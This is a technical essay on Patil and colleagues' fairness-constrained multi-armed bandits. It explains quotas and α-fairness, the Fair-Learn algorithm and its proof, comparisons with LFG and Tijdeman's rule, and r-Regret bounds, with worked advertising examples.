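# Patil, Ghalme, Nair and Narahari on fairness in the stochastic multi-armed bandit problem

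## The bandit problem and the quotas that the authors add to it

The stochastic multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In every round, an algorithm picks one of several options and receives a random reward from it, without learning what the other options would have given. The name comes from gambling machines, each with its own unknown rate of payout. Research on the problem dates back to Herbert Robbins's work in 1952, and the usual aim has been to collect as much reward as possible. In *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2021) also require that, after every round, each option has received at least a fixed share of the choices so far, within a stated tolerance.

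### One advertising slot, three advertisements

Suppose a website has one advertising slot and three advertisements that could fill it. Each visit to the site is a round. Each advertisement is an *arm*, and showing it once is a *pull*. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so the *mean reward* of arm i, written μ_i, is its chance of a click. The site's operator does not know these chances, which in this example are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Real click rates are far lower, but Patil and colleagues use these values in one of their simulations, and the values keep the arithmetic simple. The *gap* Δ_i is the best arm's mean reward minus μ_i, which is 0.2 for the second advertisement and 0.3 for the third. The *horizon* T is the total number of rounds.

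*Regret* is the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Each pull of arm i loses Δ_i on average, so

R(T) = Σ Δ_i · E[N_i,T]

where N_i,T is the number of pulls that arm i has had after T rounds, E stands for the expected value, and the sum runs over all arms. A hundred displays of the third advertisement cost the site 30 clicks.

An algorithm that settles early on whichever advertisement started well may have settled on the wrong one, while an algorithm that keeps trying all three equally loses clicks at a steady rate for ever. UCB1, a standard algorithm from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, deals with this by giving each arm an index. It pulls every arm once and from then on always pulls the arm for which

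(average reward so far) + √(2 ln t / N_i)

is highest, with t the current round and N_i the pulls that arm i has had. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an arm collects pulls and creeps upward while the arm waits, so an arm gets its turn either because it has paid well or because the algorithm still knows little about it.

The regret of UCB1 grows only as the logarithm of T, and the proof shows why. For a weaker arm to have the highest index, at least one of three things must be true. The best arm's average may have come out below its true mean by the whole of its bonus, or the weaker arm's average may have come out that far above. For any given numbers of pulls, each of these accidents has a probability of at most 1/t⁴, which is so small that together they account for fewer than four expected pulls over an unlimited number of rounds. The remaining possibility is that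 the weaker arm's bonus still exceeds half its gap, and that ends once the arm has had 8 ln T / Δ_i² pulls. Auer and colleagues conclude that UCB1 pulls a weaker arm at most 8 ln T / Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3 times in expectation. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives the regret bound:

R(T) ≤ Σ 8 ln T / Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_i

with the first sum over the weaker arms only. Over a million visits, the second advertisement gets at most about 2,767 displays and the third about 1,232, and the site loses at most some 923 clicks out of a possible 700,000. A second million visits raises the ceiling for the second advertisement by just 139 displays. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins had already proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no cleverer algorithm can improve on this except in the constants.

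### Who stands behind the weaker arms

The other two advertisers fare badly on the same figures. Half of the people who see the second advertisement click it, but it gets less than 0.3 percent of the displays in the first million visits. Its share then keeps falling towards zero because ln T grows much more slowly than T. A smaller gap only delays this. With a gap of 0.01, the upper bound on pulls is still above a million after a million rounds, so it doesn't yet limit the advertisement's share, but after a billion rounds it is about 1.66 million, under 0.2 percent of the total.

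Fairness to the arms matters when they are people or firms with some claim to be chosen, rather than slot machines. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest description of several such cases, beginning with sponsored search, where new and local businesses compete with large corporations for space beside the results and may never get seen. In a wireless network, a central access point assigns time slots to transmitters and must give each one a minimum quality of service, regardless of how valuable its traffic is. On a crowd-work platform, a planner who wants the best workers must still promise every worker some tasks, or they will not sign up. The reason for the quota differs from case to case. The crowd-work planner needs it to maintain the supply of labour, so it serves the planner's own interest as much as fairness.

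Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2020) open the conference version of *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* by writing that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had sued Facebook over the targeting of advertisements by gender, race and religion. If an algorithm learns that an advertisement brings in more revenue when shown to men, it will show it mostly to men, and a quota would guarantee women a set fraction of the displays. In March 2019, HUD had actually announced an administrative charge under the Fair Housing Act, which an administrative law judge would hear unless one of the parties chose federal court (HUD, 2019). HUD alleged that Facebook had let advertisers exclude groups of users, for instance by drawing a red line around neighbourhoods on a map, and that Facebook's own predictions of who would respond to an advertisement sorted users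 along protected lines even when the advertiser wanted a broad audience. The paper's source, MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019), reported new evidence for the second allegation.

Only the allegation about delivery resembles a bandit problem, and only loosely. The arms there are groups of users rather than advertisements. The authors assume that the algorithm can pull any arm in any round, but a platform cannot show an advertisement to a woman when the person opening the page is a man. The model fits better when the platform chooses among many users who are online at once.

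### The quota and the tolerance

Patil and colleagues attach to each arm a *quota* r_i, the minimum fraction of rounds that it must receive, and collect the quotas of all k arms in a vector r = (r_1, …, r_k). Pulls come in whole numbers, so they round the promise down. They also allow some slack, the *unfairness tolerance* α, which they count in pulls. An algorithm is *α-fair* if

⌊r_i·t⌋ − N_i,t ≤ α

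for every arm i and every round t, whatever the horizon, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If this holds with α = 0, they call the algorithm simply fair. The left side is always a whole number, so a tolerance of 0.5 promises exactly what a tolerance of 0 does. Without the rounding, the quantity r_i·t − N_i,t is the arm's *deficit*, for which the authors' own term is "fairness potential".

For an arm with a quota of 0.3, the definition works out as follows.

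| Round t | 0.3 × t | Pulls required if α = 0 | Pulls required if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |

With a quota of 30 percent and α = 0, an arm needs no pulls by round 3, but it must have had at least one by round 4 and two by round 7. An algorithm that first pulls the arm in round 8, and again in rounds 9 and 10, has given it exactly 30 percent of the pulls by round 10 but was in breach from round 4 to round 8. Requiring the quota to hold at every round matters most to someone who may leave early, or when nobody knows in advance how long the process will last.

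The condition must also hold in every run, whatever the random rewards and the algorithm's random choices. An algorithm that pulls the arm with probability 0.3 in each round, independently, meets the quota on average. But in 24 percent of runs it never pulls the arm in the first four rounds, and in 33 percent it pulls the arm fewer than two times in the first seven. This algorithm would satisfy an earlier definition by Fengjiao Li, Jia Liu and Bo Ji, which requires only that the quota hold on average and in the long run.

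Because α is a fixed number of pulls, it matters less as the rounds accumulate. With α = 10, an arm with a quota of 0.3 may wait until round 37 for its first pull. After a million rounds, the arm's quota is 300,000 pulls, and it may still fall at most ten short.

In a master's thesis written under Narahari, Patil (2019) points out that the definition is practical for anyone who has to judge a system from outside. Research on fairness in bandits had centred on how the algorithm reaches its decisions. For example, Matthew Joseph and colleagues required in 2016 that an algorithm never prefer a worse arm to a better one. A quota concerns the outcome, so an auditor can check it with the quotas, the tolerance and a log of which arm the system pulled in each round, without the code, the rewards or the true means. One breach in the log proves that the system is not α-fair, but a log without breaches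 covers only a single run, so confidence about other runs has to come from a proof about the algorithm.

### How large a quota

The user supplies the list of arms, the quotas, the tolerance and an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB1. The authors' rule, Fair-Learn, runs that algorithm while enforcing the quotas. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The user does not need to supply the horizon or guess the mean rewards.

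Setting the quotas is the hard part, and the authors take them as given. In the conference paper, Patil and colleagues call them "exogenously specified", meaning that they come from outside the model. The journal version has "endogenously" instead, evidently a slip, since the quotas are still an input there. The authors do require each quota to be less than 1/k, where k is the number of arms. They justify this limit by proportionality, since 1/k is an equal share and guaranteeing one arm more than that would itself be unfair.

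This is persuasive if the arms have equal claims, as crowd workers might, but less so in the paper's leading example. If women make up 60 percent of the people looking for housing, a proportional share of the displays is 0.6, which is above the limit of one half for two arms. The journal version relaxes the limit to 1/(k−1), which for two arms allows any pair of quotas that add up to less than 1. Quotas below 1/k always add up to less than 1, but users of the wider limit have to check the total separately. For example, three arms could each have a quota of 0.4, which is below the new limit of one half, but together they would require 120 percent of the rounds.

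Patil and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls for their moral case. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks what rules free and equal people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. Patil and colleagues suggest that such people would accept a rule guaranteeing a minimum share. This seems right as far as it goes, since somebody who might turn out to be the third advertisement would be unlikely to accept 0.12 percent of the displays. Because nobody behind the veil knows which arm will be theirs, nobody has grounds to ask for unequal quotas.

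But the argument does not determine the size of the quota. The total number of pulls is T under any rule, so a person with an equal chance of being any of the k arms expects T/k pulls with or without quotas. A quota changes how unequal the shares are. How much inequality people would tolerate depends on their attitude to risk and on whether they have a stake in the clicks or finished tasks lost because of the quota. If they cared only about how many pulls the worst-placed arm gets, they would choose a quota of 1/k for each arm, which would leave no rounds for favouring the best arm. Any lower quota needs a further reason, and the authors do not offer one. The quotas in their simulations, such as 0.05 for each of ten arms, are meant to show how the algorithms behave.

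In the Facebook case, the two sides negotiated the figures. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a court approved a settlement in June 2022 under which Meta, Facebook's parent company, developed a new system to reduce disparities in who sees housing advertisements. The Justice Department later announced that the two sides had agreed on the system's compliance targets, with court oversight until June 2026.

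### From preprint to journal

The work appeared in several versions, not all with the same results. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) posted the first preprint, *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, in May and a second in July. Patil submitted the thesis the same year. The conference paper appeared in 2020 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the extended version in June 2021.

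The main change is to the bound on r-Regret, the expected reward lost compared with the best policy that also keeps the quotas. In both preprints the authors state a bound that grows as ln T. From the conference paper on, they state that the bound is constant for large enough T. Both statements rest on nearly the same inequality. Its logarithmic part covers only those weaker arms whose quotas have so far brought them fewer than 8 ln T / Δ_i² pulls. If every weaker arm has a quota above zero, no such arm remains once T is large enough, because r_i·T grows faster than ln T. The Indian Institute of Science's *How do we make stochastic bandits fair?*, a summary of the journal paper by Narahari's group, still gives the older figure of O(log T) for the regret.

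Besides the wider limit on quotas, the journal version adds experiments. Patil and colleagues run their rule with Thompson sampling, another standard bandit algorithm, in place of UCB1. They also examine how evenly the rule spaces an arm's pulls over time, and they show that the guarantee can fail when quotas exceed 1/(k−1), using an example with twelve arms, three of which have quotas of 0.3.

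## Keeping every arm at its quota in every round

Fair-Learn overrides the bandit algorithm inside it, the *learner*, only when an arm has fallen too far behind. Each round t has four steps:

1. Compute every arm's deficit as it stood after the previous round, r_i·(t − 1) − N_i,t−1.
2. If any deficit exceeds α, pull the arm with the largest deficit.
3. If none does, let the learner choose.
4. Record the pull and its reward.

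The learner has access to the whole record, so it also learns from pulls that it did not choose.

### Ten rounds with a stubborn learner

The table gives the deficits at the start of each round for three arms with quotas of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, when the tolerance is 0 and the learner always chooses arm 1.

| Round | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Who chooses | Arm pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | learner | 1 |
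| 2 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Fair-Learn | 2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | Fair-Learn | 3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.25 | learner | 1 |
| 5 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Fair-Learn | 2 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Fair-Learn | 3 |
| 7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | learner | 1 |
| 8 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −0.25 | Fair-Learn | 2 |
| 9 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0 | learner | 1 |
| 10 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 0.25 | Fair-Learn | 3 |

After round 10, the quotas require 2, 3 and 2 pulls, and the arms have had 4, 3 and 3. No arm fell below its quota at any point.

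Fair-Learn acts on a deficit only once it exceeds α. Arm 3 is already half a pull behind when it gets its first turn. With α = 0, a breach begins only when a deficit reaches 1, so an arm can be almost one pull behind without a breach. A breach could occur if several arms neared that limit at the same time, because only one of them can be pulled in the next round.

### Why no deficit reaches the limit

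Patil and colleagues prove that this cannot happen, whatever the learner does, if every quota is below 1/(k − 1) and the quotas add up to less than 1. In the case that is easiest to follow, with four arms and α = 0, their proof divides deficits from 0 to 1 pull into three equal bands. The claim is that after every round, no arm is above the bands, at most one is in the top band, at most two are in the top two, and at most three are in all three combined.

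After round 1 this is true, because one arm's deficit is well below 0 and the others' are no larger than their quotas. Suppose it is true after some later round. In the next round, the deficit of any arm that Fair-Learn doesn't pull rises by that arm's quota, which is less than a third, so the arm climbs at most one band. The pulled arm's deficit drops by 1 minus its quota, which takes the arm to the lowest band or below 0 even if it started near the top.

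If some deficit is above 0, Fair-Learn pulls the arm that is furthest behind. The top band holds at most one arm, so if there is an arm there, Fair-Learn pulls it and no deficit crosses 1. If the top two bands held two arms, one of them has now dropped, and only the other can move up into the top band. Likewise, if the bands held three arms, at most two can move up into the top two. The quotas add up to less than 1, so the deficits add up to less than 0 and at least one arm must be ahead of its quota. At most three arms are therefore in the bands, and the claim holds again.

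The learner chooses an arm only when no deficit is above 0. In the next round, an arm's deficit can rise no further than the lowest band, so no choice can break the quota guarantee. For k arms and any tolerance α, the same argument uses k − 1 bands between α and α + 1.

The limit on quotas stops an arm from climbing two bands at once. In the AAAI version, Patil and colleagues used k bands of width 1/k, so they needed quotas below 1/k. In the journal version, they also observed that one arm is always ahead of its quota, so they could drop one band and widen the others.

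The final step of the proof has a small gap. The proof shows that every deficit stays below α + 1, and Patil et al. conclude that the rounded-down shortfall is at most α, which follows only if α is a whole number. With α = 0.5, quotas of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.49, and a learner that always chooses arm 1, Fair-Learn first overrides the learner in round 3. It can then pull only one of the other two arms, so the third arm has no pulls when its quota requires one. That shortfall of 1 exceeds the tolerance of 0.5. Users can avoid this by rounding α down before they start.

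### Quotas above the limit

Patil and colleagues report a simulation with larger quotas in which the guarantee fails. It has twelve arms, three with quotas of 0.3 and nine with 0.01, for a total of 0.99. The limit for twelve arms is 1/11, or about 0.09, so an arm with a quota of 0.3 can move up several bands in a single round. With α = 0, the largest deficit went above 1 but stayed below 2.

The failure comes early enough to trace by hand. If the learner chooses arm 1 in round 1 and ties go to the lower-numbered arm, Fair-Learn then makes every choice up to round 20, and the quotas hold until the end of round 19.

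| Round | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Largest deficit among arms 4–12 | Arm pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 19 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 20 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 3 |

In round 18, Fair-Learn pulls arm 6 because its deficit is slightly larger than the others. The algorithm compares only the sizes of the deficits, not how fast they grow. Arm 6 has a quota of 0.01 and would take another 83 rounds to fall a full pull behind, while arms 1 to 3 are only three rounds away from doing so. As a result, arm 3 has had five pulls after round 20, when its quota requires six.

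A 1980 rule by R. Tijdeman does take the speed into account. It solves the chairman assignment problem, in which a union of several states chooses a chairman every year so that at any time each state has supplied its proper share of the chairmen. According to Huang and Tian (2026), in *Primitive periods in greedy chip-firing games*, the rule first excludes any state that another turn would put too far ahead, then picks the state whose deficit would reach a fixed ceiling soonest. For d states whose shares add up to 1, it keeps every state within 1 − 1/(2d − 2) turns of its exact share at all times, according to Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem*. That is less than one turn, so every state always meets its rounded-down quota.

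This gives a way to keep any set of quotas that adds up to at most 1. The learner counts as one more state, whose share is whatever the quotas leave over, and it can pull any arm when its turn comes. In the twelve-arm example, the learner would get about one round in a hundred, and no arm would ever fall below its quota. Baruah, Cohen and colleagues defined a similar standard for sharing computer processors between tasks. They call a schedule proportionately fair if at every moment each task has received its exact share, rounded down or up. The lower bound in that condition is the quota with α = 0.

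So the open question is about Fair-Learn, not whether such quotas can be kept. After the simulation, Patil and colleagues conjecture that Fair-Learn is (α + 1)-fair for any quotas that add up to less than 1, meaning that the shortfall grows by at most one pull. In their closing discussion, the conjecture becomes that an α-fair guarantee is achievable. Their own simulation contradicts this second version if it refers to Fair-Learn, but if it refers to algorithms in general, it follows from Tijdeman's theorem.

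A weaker bound on Fair-Learn's shortfall comes from a puzzle called the cup game. On each turn of its simplest form, one player divides up to one unit of water among n cups, and the other then removes up to one unit from one cup. *Achieving Optimal Backlog in the Vanilla Multi-Processor Cup Game* (2019) includes a proof that always choosing the fullest cup keeps the water level in every cup within a constant multiple of log n. The part of each arm's deficit above α behaves like the water in a cup, with the quotas as the amounts poured.

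The usual argument for the game also gives an explicit figure. Consider the average deficit of the j arms that are furthest behind, just after a pull. If the arm that received the pull has left this group, it was at least as far behind as any of them before the pull. The group's average is then no higher than the average of all j + 1 arms was, and one round's quotas can have raised that by at most 1/(j + 1). If the arm is still in the group, its pull cancels out whatever the quotas added. Working down from all k arms, whose average deficit is negative, to the single worst arm gives

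r_i·t − N_i,t ≤ α + r_i + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

for any quotas that add up to at most 1. With three arms and a whole-number α, the shortfall is then at most α + 1, as the conjecture says. In the twelve-arm example it is at most two pulls, where the simulation found one, and with a hundred arms it is at most α + 5. From four arms upwards the bound does not cover every set of quotas, and there the conjecture appears to be still open.

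Huang and Tian show that if the shares are fractions adding up to 1, always choosing the arm with the largest deficit eventually leads to a repeating cycle in which every arm gets exactly its share. This doesn't answer the question, because it describes the long run and sets no limit on how far an arm can fall behind along the way. They also cite a result by Don Coppersmith and colleagues on a close variant of the rule. When the shares may change from round to round, the worst-case deficit under that variant is exactly 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. Fair-Learn's quotas stay fixed, which leaves fewer ways for a large deficit to build up, so the conjecture may well be true.

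### Long gaps between pulls

Even when every quota holds, an arm may go a long time with hardly any pulls. Patil and colleagues ran Fair-Learn on five arms, each with a quota of 0.01, for 25,000 rounds. Once the learner had identified the best arm with enough confidence, each weaker arm settled into one pull every hundred rounds. But arm 2, the second best, received only 9 pulls between rounds 5,000 and 15,000, compared with the 100 it would have received at that rate.

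The reason is that exploratory pulls count towards later quotas. By round 15,000, arm 2's quota is 150 pulls. If the tolerance was 0, the arm must have had about 141 pulls by round 5,000, when its quota required only 50. The learner had tried it often at the beginning because it looked promising, so it needed far fewer pulls over the next 10,000 rounds to meet its quota.

Uneven spacing between pulls may not matter to an advertiser who pays for a total number of displays, but it matters a great deal to a crowd worker who needs tasks every week, or to a firm that takes over an advertisement at round 5,000 and then gets 0.09 percent of the displays instead of 1 percent. An auditor who checks only the running totals would find nothing wrong. Patil, Ghalme, Nair and Narahari leave designing an algorithm with evenly spaced pulls to future work.

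Tijdeman's rule, with the learner as an extra member of the union, would keep each arm's scheduled pulls within one of its exact share at all times, and so within two of it over any stretch of rounds. An arm with a quota of 0.01 would never go 200 rounds without a pull, and it would get at least 99 pulls in any 10,000 rounds. The drawback is that exploratory pulls would no longer count towards the quotas, so weaker arms would receive more pulls in total.

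### The closest earlier method

Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, had already combined minimum shares with learning, in an algorithm called Learning with Fairness Guarantee (LFG). It gives each arm a *virtual queue*, a counter that goes up by the arm's quota every round and down by one whenever the arm gets a pull, but never below zero. LFG then ranks the arms by

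(virtual queue) + η · (weight) · (optimistic estimate of the mean reward)

where the weight reflects how much the arm's reward matters, and the user sets η. With a small η, the queues dominate and the arms reach their quotas quickly. With a large η, rewards dominate. If all weights are 1 and the algorithm pulls one arm per round, a weaker arm has to wait until its queue exceeds the best arm's by roughly η·Δ_i. At η = 100 and a gap of 0.3, that is about 30 pulls.

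LFG therefore lets a shortfall build up that Fair-Learn would correct. It guarantees only *asymptotic fairness*, which means that the quotas hold on average and in the long run. Li and colleagues also give a loose bound on the long-run average of the queues' combined length. For the three arms in the ten-round example, with η = 100, this bound is about 1,218 pulls.

In return, LFG covers more cases. It can pull several arms per round, and it allows for arms that are sometimes unavailable, such as a wireless transmitter with a poor connection or a crowd worker who is busy. It also handles any quotas that some policy could meet with a little to spare, including those in the twelve-arm example. Patil and colleagues write that their guarantee extends to this setting because it does not depend on the learner. But the guarantee cannot hold when arms can be unavailable, because an arm with a quota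 of 0.3 that is absent for the first four rounds is below its quota at round 4 under any algorithm.

The virtual queue also avoids one cause of long gaps. It never falls below zero, so a surplus from early exploration doesn't carry over, and the arm begins to build up a new claim straight away. In a later version of the method, *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Sleeping Arms and Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) replace the queue with the arm's deficit, or zero if the deficit is negative, to prevent rounding errors from accumulating. As a result, early surpluses count towards later quotas, as they do in Fair-Learn.

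How long LFG takes to meet the quotas depends on η. Li and colleagues tested it on three arms with quotas of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Each arm was available 70 to 90 percent of the time, and LFG could pull up to two per round. After 20,000 rounds, LFG met all the quotas at every setting of η from 1 to 1,000, while a similar algorithm without quotas gave the weakest arm only 0.4 of the rounds, below its quota of 0.5. But with η = 1,000, that arm was still below its quota under LFG at round 10,000. Li and colleagues considered η = 100 a good compromise.

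Patil and colleagues compared LFG with Fair-UCB, which is Fair-Learn with UCB1 as its learner. The first comparison used three arms with mean rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the same quotas as in the ten-round example, and α = 0. Over 200 rounds, the largest deficit stayed within its limit throughout under Fair-UCB but kept growing under LFG. Over 100,000 rounds, the largest deficit divided by the number of rounds dropped to near zero almost immediately under Fair-UCB, and only gradually under LFG.

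The direction of this result is what one would expect from the two guarantees, but its size depends on η, which Patil et al. do not list among their simulation parameters. They do say that LFG's deficit levels off only after more than 20,000 rounds. With these means and quotas, the third arm's queue should level off after about 1.2·η rounds, which would put η above 16,000. If so, the comparison uses a far slower setting of LFG than any its developers tested.

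The second comparison was of r-Regret, the loss relative to the best policy that keeps the quotas. With ten arms whose mean rewards were close together, a quota of 0.05 for each arm, and a million rounds, Fair-UCB and LFG performed about equally well. This result is slightly better than a tie for Fair-UCB, because it kept every arm at its quota throughout. An algorithm that is behind on the weaker arms' quotas has had more rounds to spend on the best arm, which lowers its r-Regret and can even make it negative.

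## What the quotas cost in lost reward

Quotas reduce reward even when the algorithm knows from the start which arm is best. Patil and colleagues show this with two arms, each with a quota of one third. Their example policy pulls arm 2, the weaker one, every third round and arm 1 otherwise. With a tolerance of zero, no policy that meets the quotas can get more reward, because this one pulls arm 2 only as often as its quota requires. Its ordinary regret is still Δ_2 · ⌊T/3⌋, which grows in proportion to T. If the gap Δ_2 is 0.2, the policy loses about 66,700 clicks per million visits.

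Ordinary regret is therefore a poor measure of how well an algorithm learns under quotas. Patil and colleagues use r-Regret instead, which they define as

R^r(T) = Σ Δ_i · (E[N_i,T] − max(0, ⌊r_i·T⌋ − α))

The subtracted term is the number of pulls that a policy with full knowledge would give a weaker arm, namely its quota less the tolerance. In the two-arm example, r-Regret is zero. For any algorithm, the definition splits ordinary regret into two costs:

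R(T) = Σ Δ_i · max(0, ⌊r_i·T⌋ − α) + R^r(T)

The sum is the reward lost to the quotas. A user can estimate it before launch by guessing the gaps, and better learning won't reduce it. r-Regret is the reward the algorithm loses because it has to learn which arm is best.

Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2022), in *On Penalization in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, find the same linear loss in a different model. Their model subtracts a penalty A_i from the reward for every pull by which arm i falls short of its quota at the end. Someone who knew all the mean rewards would still lose T · Σ r_i · min(Δ_i, A_i). If each penalty is at least as large as the arm's gap, meeting the quotas minimizes the loss, which then equals the loss from the quotas for α = 0, apart from rounding.

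### When forced pulls do the exploring

The r-Regret bound for Fair-UCB comes from counting the pulls of a weaker arm i. Fair-Learn forces a pull only while the arm's deficit exceeds α, so it forces none once the arm has had r_i·T − α pulls. Once the arm has also had 8 ln T / Δ_i² pulls, UCB1 chooses it only through the rare accidents in its own regret proof, so

E[N_i,T] ≤ max(r_i·T − α, 8 ln T / Δ_i²) + 1 + π²/3

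The bound contains the larger of the two numbers, not their sum, because UCB1 learns from forced pulls as well as from its own. Subtracting the pulls that the best fair policy would make gives

R^r(T) ≤ Σ Δ_i · (8 ln T / Δ_i² − (r_i·T − α)) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_i

where the first sum covers only those weaker arms for which r_i·T − α is below 8 ln T / Δ_i². Patil and colleagues ignore rounding here, which can add at most one pull per arm.

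If an arm's quota requires more than 8 ln T / Δ_i² pulls, those pulls provide all the exploration UCB1 needs, so the arm drops out of the first sum and adds only a constant to the bound. If the quota requires fewer, UCB1 makes the remaining pulls, and these count as r-Regret. Exploratory pulls also count towards later quotas, so r-Regret can fall over time, whereas ordinary regret never does.

For the three advertisements with mean rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 and quotas of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, the bound on the loss from learning stays constant at just over two clicks after about 5,800 rounds. The quotas reduce the number of clicks in a million visits by 135,000, from a possible 700,000. In a case like this, nearly all the loss comes from the choice of quotas.

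A constant bound is consistent with Lai and Robbins's result that regret must grow at least logarithmically. The algorithm still makes the exploratory pulls, but the benchmark makes them too, so the reward lost on them cancels out of the regret.

The constant bound holds only if every weaker arm has a positive quota. An arm with a quota of zero keeps its term of 8 ln T / Δ_i however long the process runs. This matters to a user who wants to protect only some of the arms, such as a search engine that promises space to local businesses and nothing to large advertisers. Patil and colleagues omit this condition from the theorem, which gives constant r-Regret "for large enough T", but they state it in a remark after the theorem in the journal version.

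In the same remark, they add that under this condition any learner will work if it has a consistent estimate of the mean rewards, such as the plain average, but this claim is too broad. Suppose the best arm has no quota and its first pull gives no reward. A learner that always picks the arm with the highest average may then never try the best arm again, and so lose reward at a steady rate. Such a learner needs a positive quota for the best arm too, while UCB1 doesn't because it adds a bonus for uncertainty.

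Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Linear Constraints*, prove a constant r-Regret bound for a different algorithm, UCB-LP, which can also pull several arms per round. Their setup assumes positive quotas. UCB-LP draws arms at random and meets the quotas only in expectation, so constant r-Regret does not require Fair-UCB or its strict guarantee.

It is harder to say whether the top-up term could be much smaller. Fang and colleagues prove that in at least one setting their algorithm, UCB1 with an extra bonus for arms below their quotas, loses at least Δ_i · (ln T / Δ_i² − r_i·T) on the arms whose quotas are worth keeping. This is the top-up term with 1 in place of 8. The result suggests that the term has the right form for algorithms of this family, but it is not a lower bound for Fair-UCB.

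### The worst case over all gaps

The bound above becomes useless when a gap is tiny, because 8 ln T / Δ_i grows without limit as Δ_i shrinks. But pulling an arm that is almost as good as the best one loses little reward. We can therefore split the arms by whether their gap is above or below a threshold β, and treat the two groups differently.

Arms with gaps of at most β lose at most β per pull. They cannot have more than T pulls between them, so together they lose at most β·T. An arm with a larger gap loses at most 8 ln T / Δ_i beyond its quota, apart from the constant, and this is less than 8 ln T / β. For k arms, the total is at most

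β·T + 8k ln T / β + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_i

A larger β raises the first term and lowers the second. They are equal when β = √(8k ln T / T), which gives

R^r(T) ≤ √(32·k·T·ln T) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_i

For a fixed number of arms, this is O(√(T ln T)), the rate Patil and colleagues state. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses the same split to derive a worst-case bound for UCB without quotas.

Patil and colleagues give a shorter argument, but one step is unjustified. They drop the quota term from the definition of r-Regret and then treat the remaining pulls as those of UCB1 running without quotas. But those pulls include the ones forced by the quotas, whose number grows in proportion to T. The result still holds because the split between small and large gaps does not depend on that step.

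No algorithm is likely to do much better in the worst case. Fang and colleagues show that, in their penalty model, every algorithm loses at least a constant times (1 − Σ r_i) · √((k − 1)·T) for some set of mean rewards. Here 1 − Σ r_i is the share of rounds that the quotas leave free, so there is less to lose by learning slowly when the quotas fix more rounds in advance.

### Ordinary regret with quotas

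A user who wants to know the whole bill needs a bound on ordinary regret. The same count of pulls gives

R(T) ≤ Σ_A (r_i·T − α) · Δ_i + Σ_B 8 ln T / Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_i

Group A contains the weaker arms for which r_i·T − α is at least 8 ln T / Δ_i², and group B contains the other weaker arms. The reward lost to an arm in group A grows linearly with T, while the reward lost to an arm in group B is no more than it would be under UCB1 alone. The theorem in the conference and journal versions takes both sums over group B, but the proof in Patil and colleagues' extended version ends with the correct groups.

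### The authors' main example, worked through

The instance that Patil and colleagues use most has ten arms and a million rounds. The best arm has a mean reward of 0.8, and the other nine fall short of it by 0.02 for arm 2 up to 0.10 for arm 10, in steps of 0.01. Every arm has a quota of 0.05, or 50,000 pulls. The figures below are calculated from the bounds with α = 0, not taken from the simulations.

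The nine gaps add up to 0.54, so the quotas alone reduce the reward by 50,000 × 0.54 = 27,000, out of a possible 800,000. The table shows how much the bound adds for exploration.

| Arm | Gap | Pulls needed for exploration (8 ln T / Δ²) | Pulls beyond the quota | Reward lost on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 276,310 | 226,310 | 4,526 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 122,805 | 72,805 | 2,184 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 69,078 | 19,078 | 763 |
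| 5 | 0.05 | 44,210 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 11,052 | 0 | 0 |

Arms 6 to 9 also need no extra pulls. The r-Regret bound is therefore about 7,500, nearly all of it from arms 2 to 4. The bound on ordinary regret is about 34,500, compared with about 21,300 for UCB1 on the same instance without quotas. The worst-case formula gives about 66,500 for r-Regret because it must hold for every possible set of gaps.

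A million rounds is not "large enough" for the constant bound to apply here. Arm 2 meets the condition only after about 6.3 million rounds, when 0.05·T exceeds 8 ln T / 0.02². From then on, the r-Regret bound is 2.3. The wait is long when some arms are nearly as good as the best one, and halving the smallest gap makes it more than four times as long.

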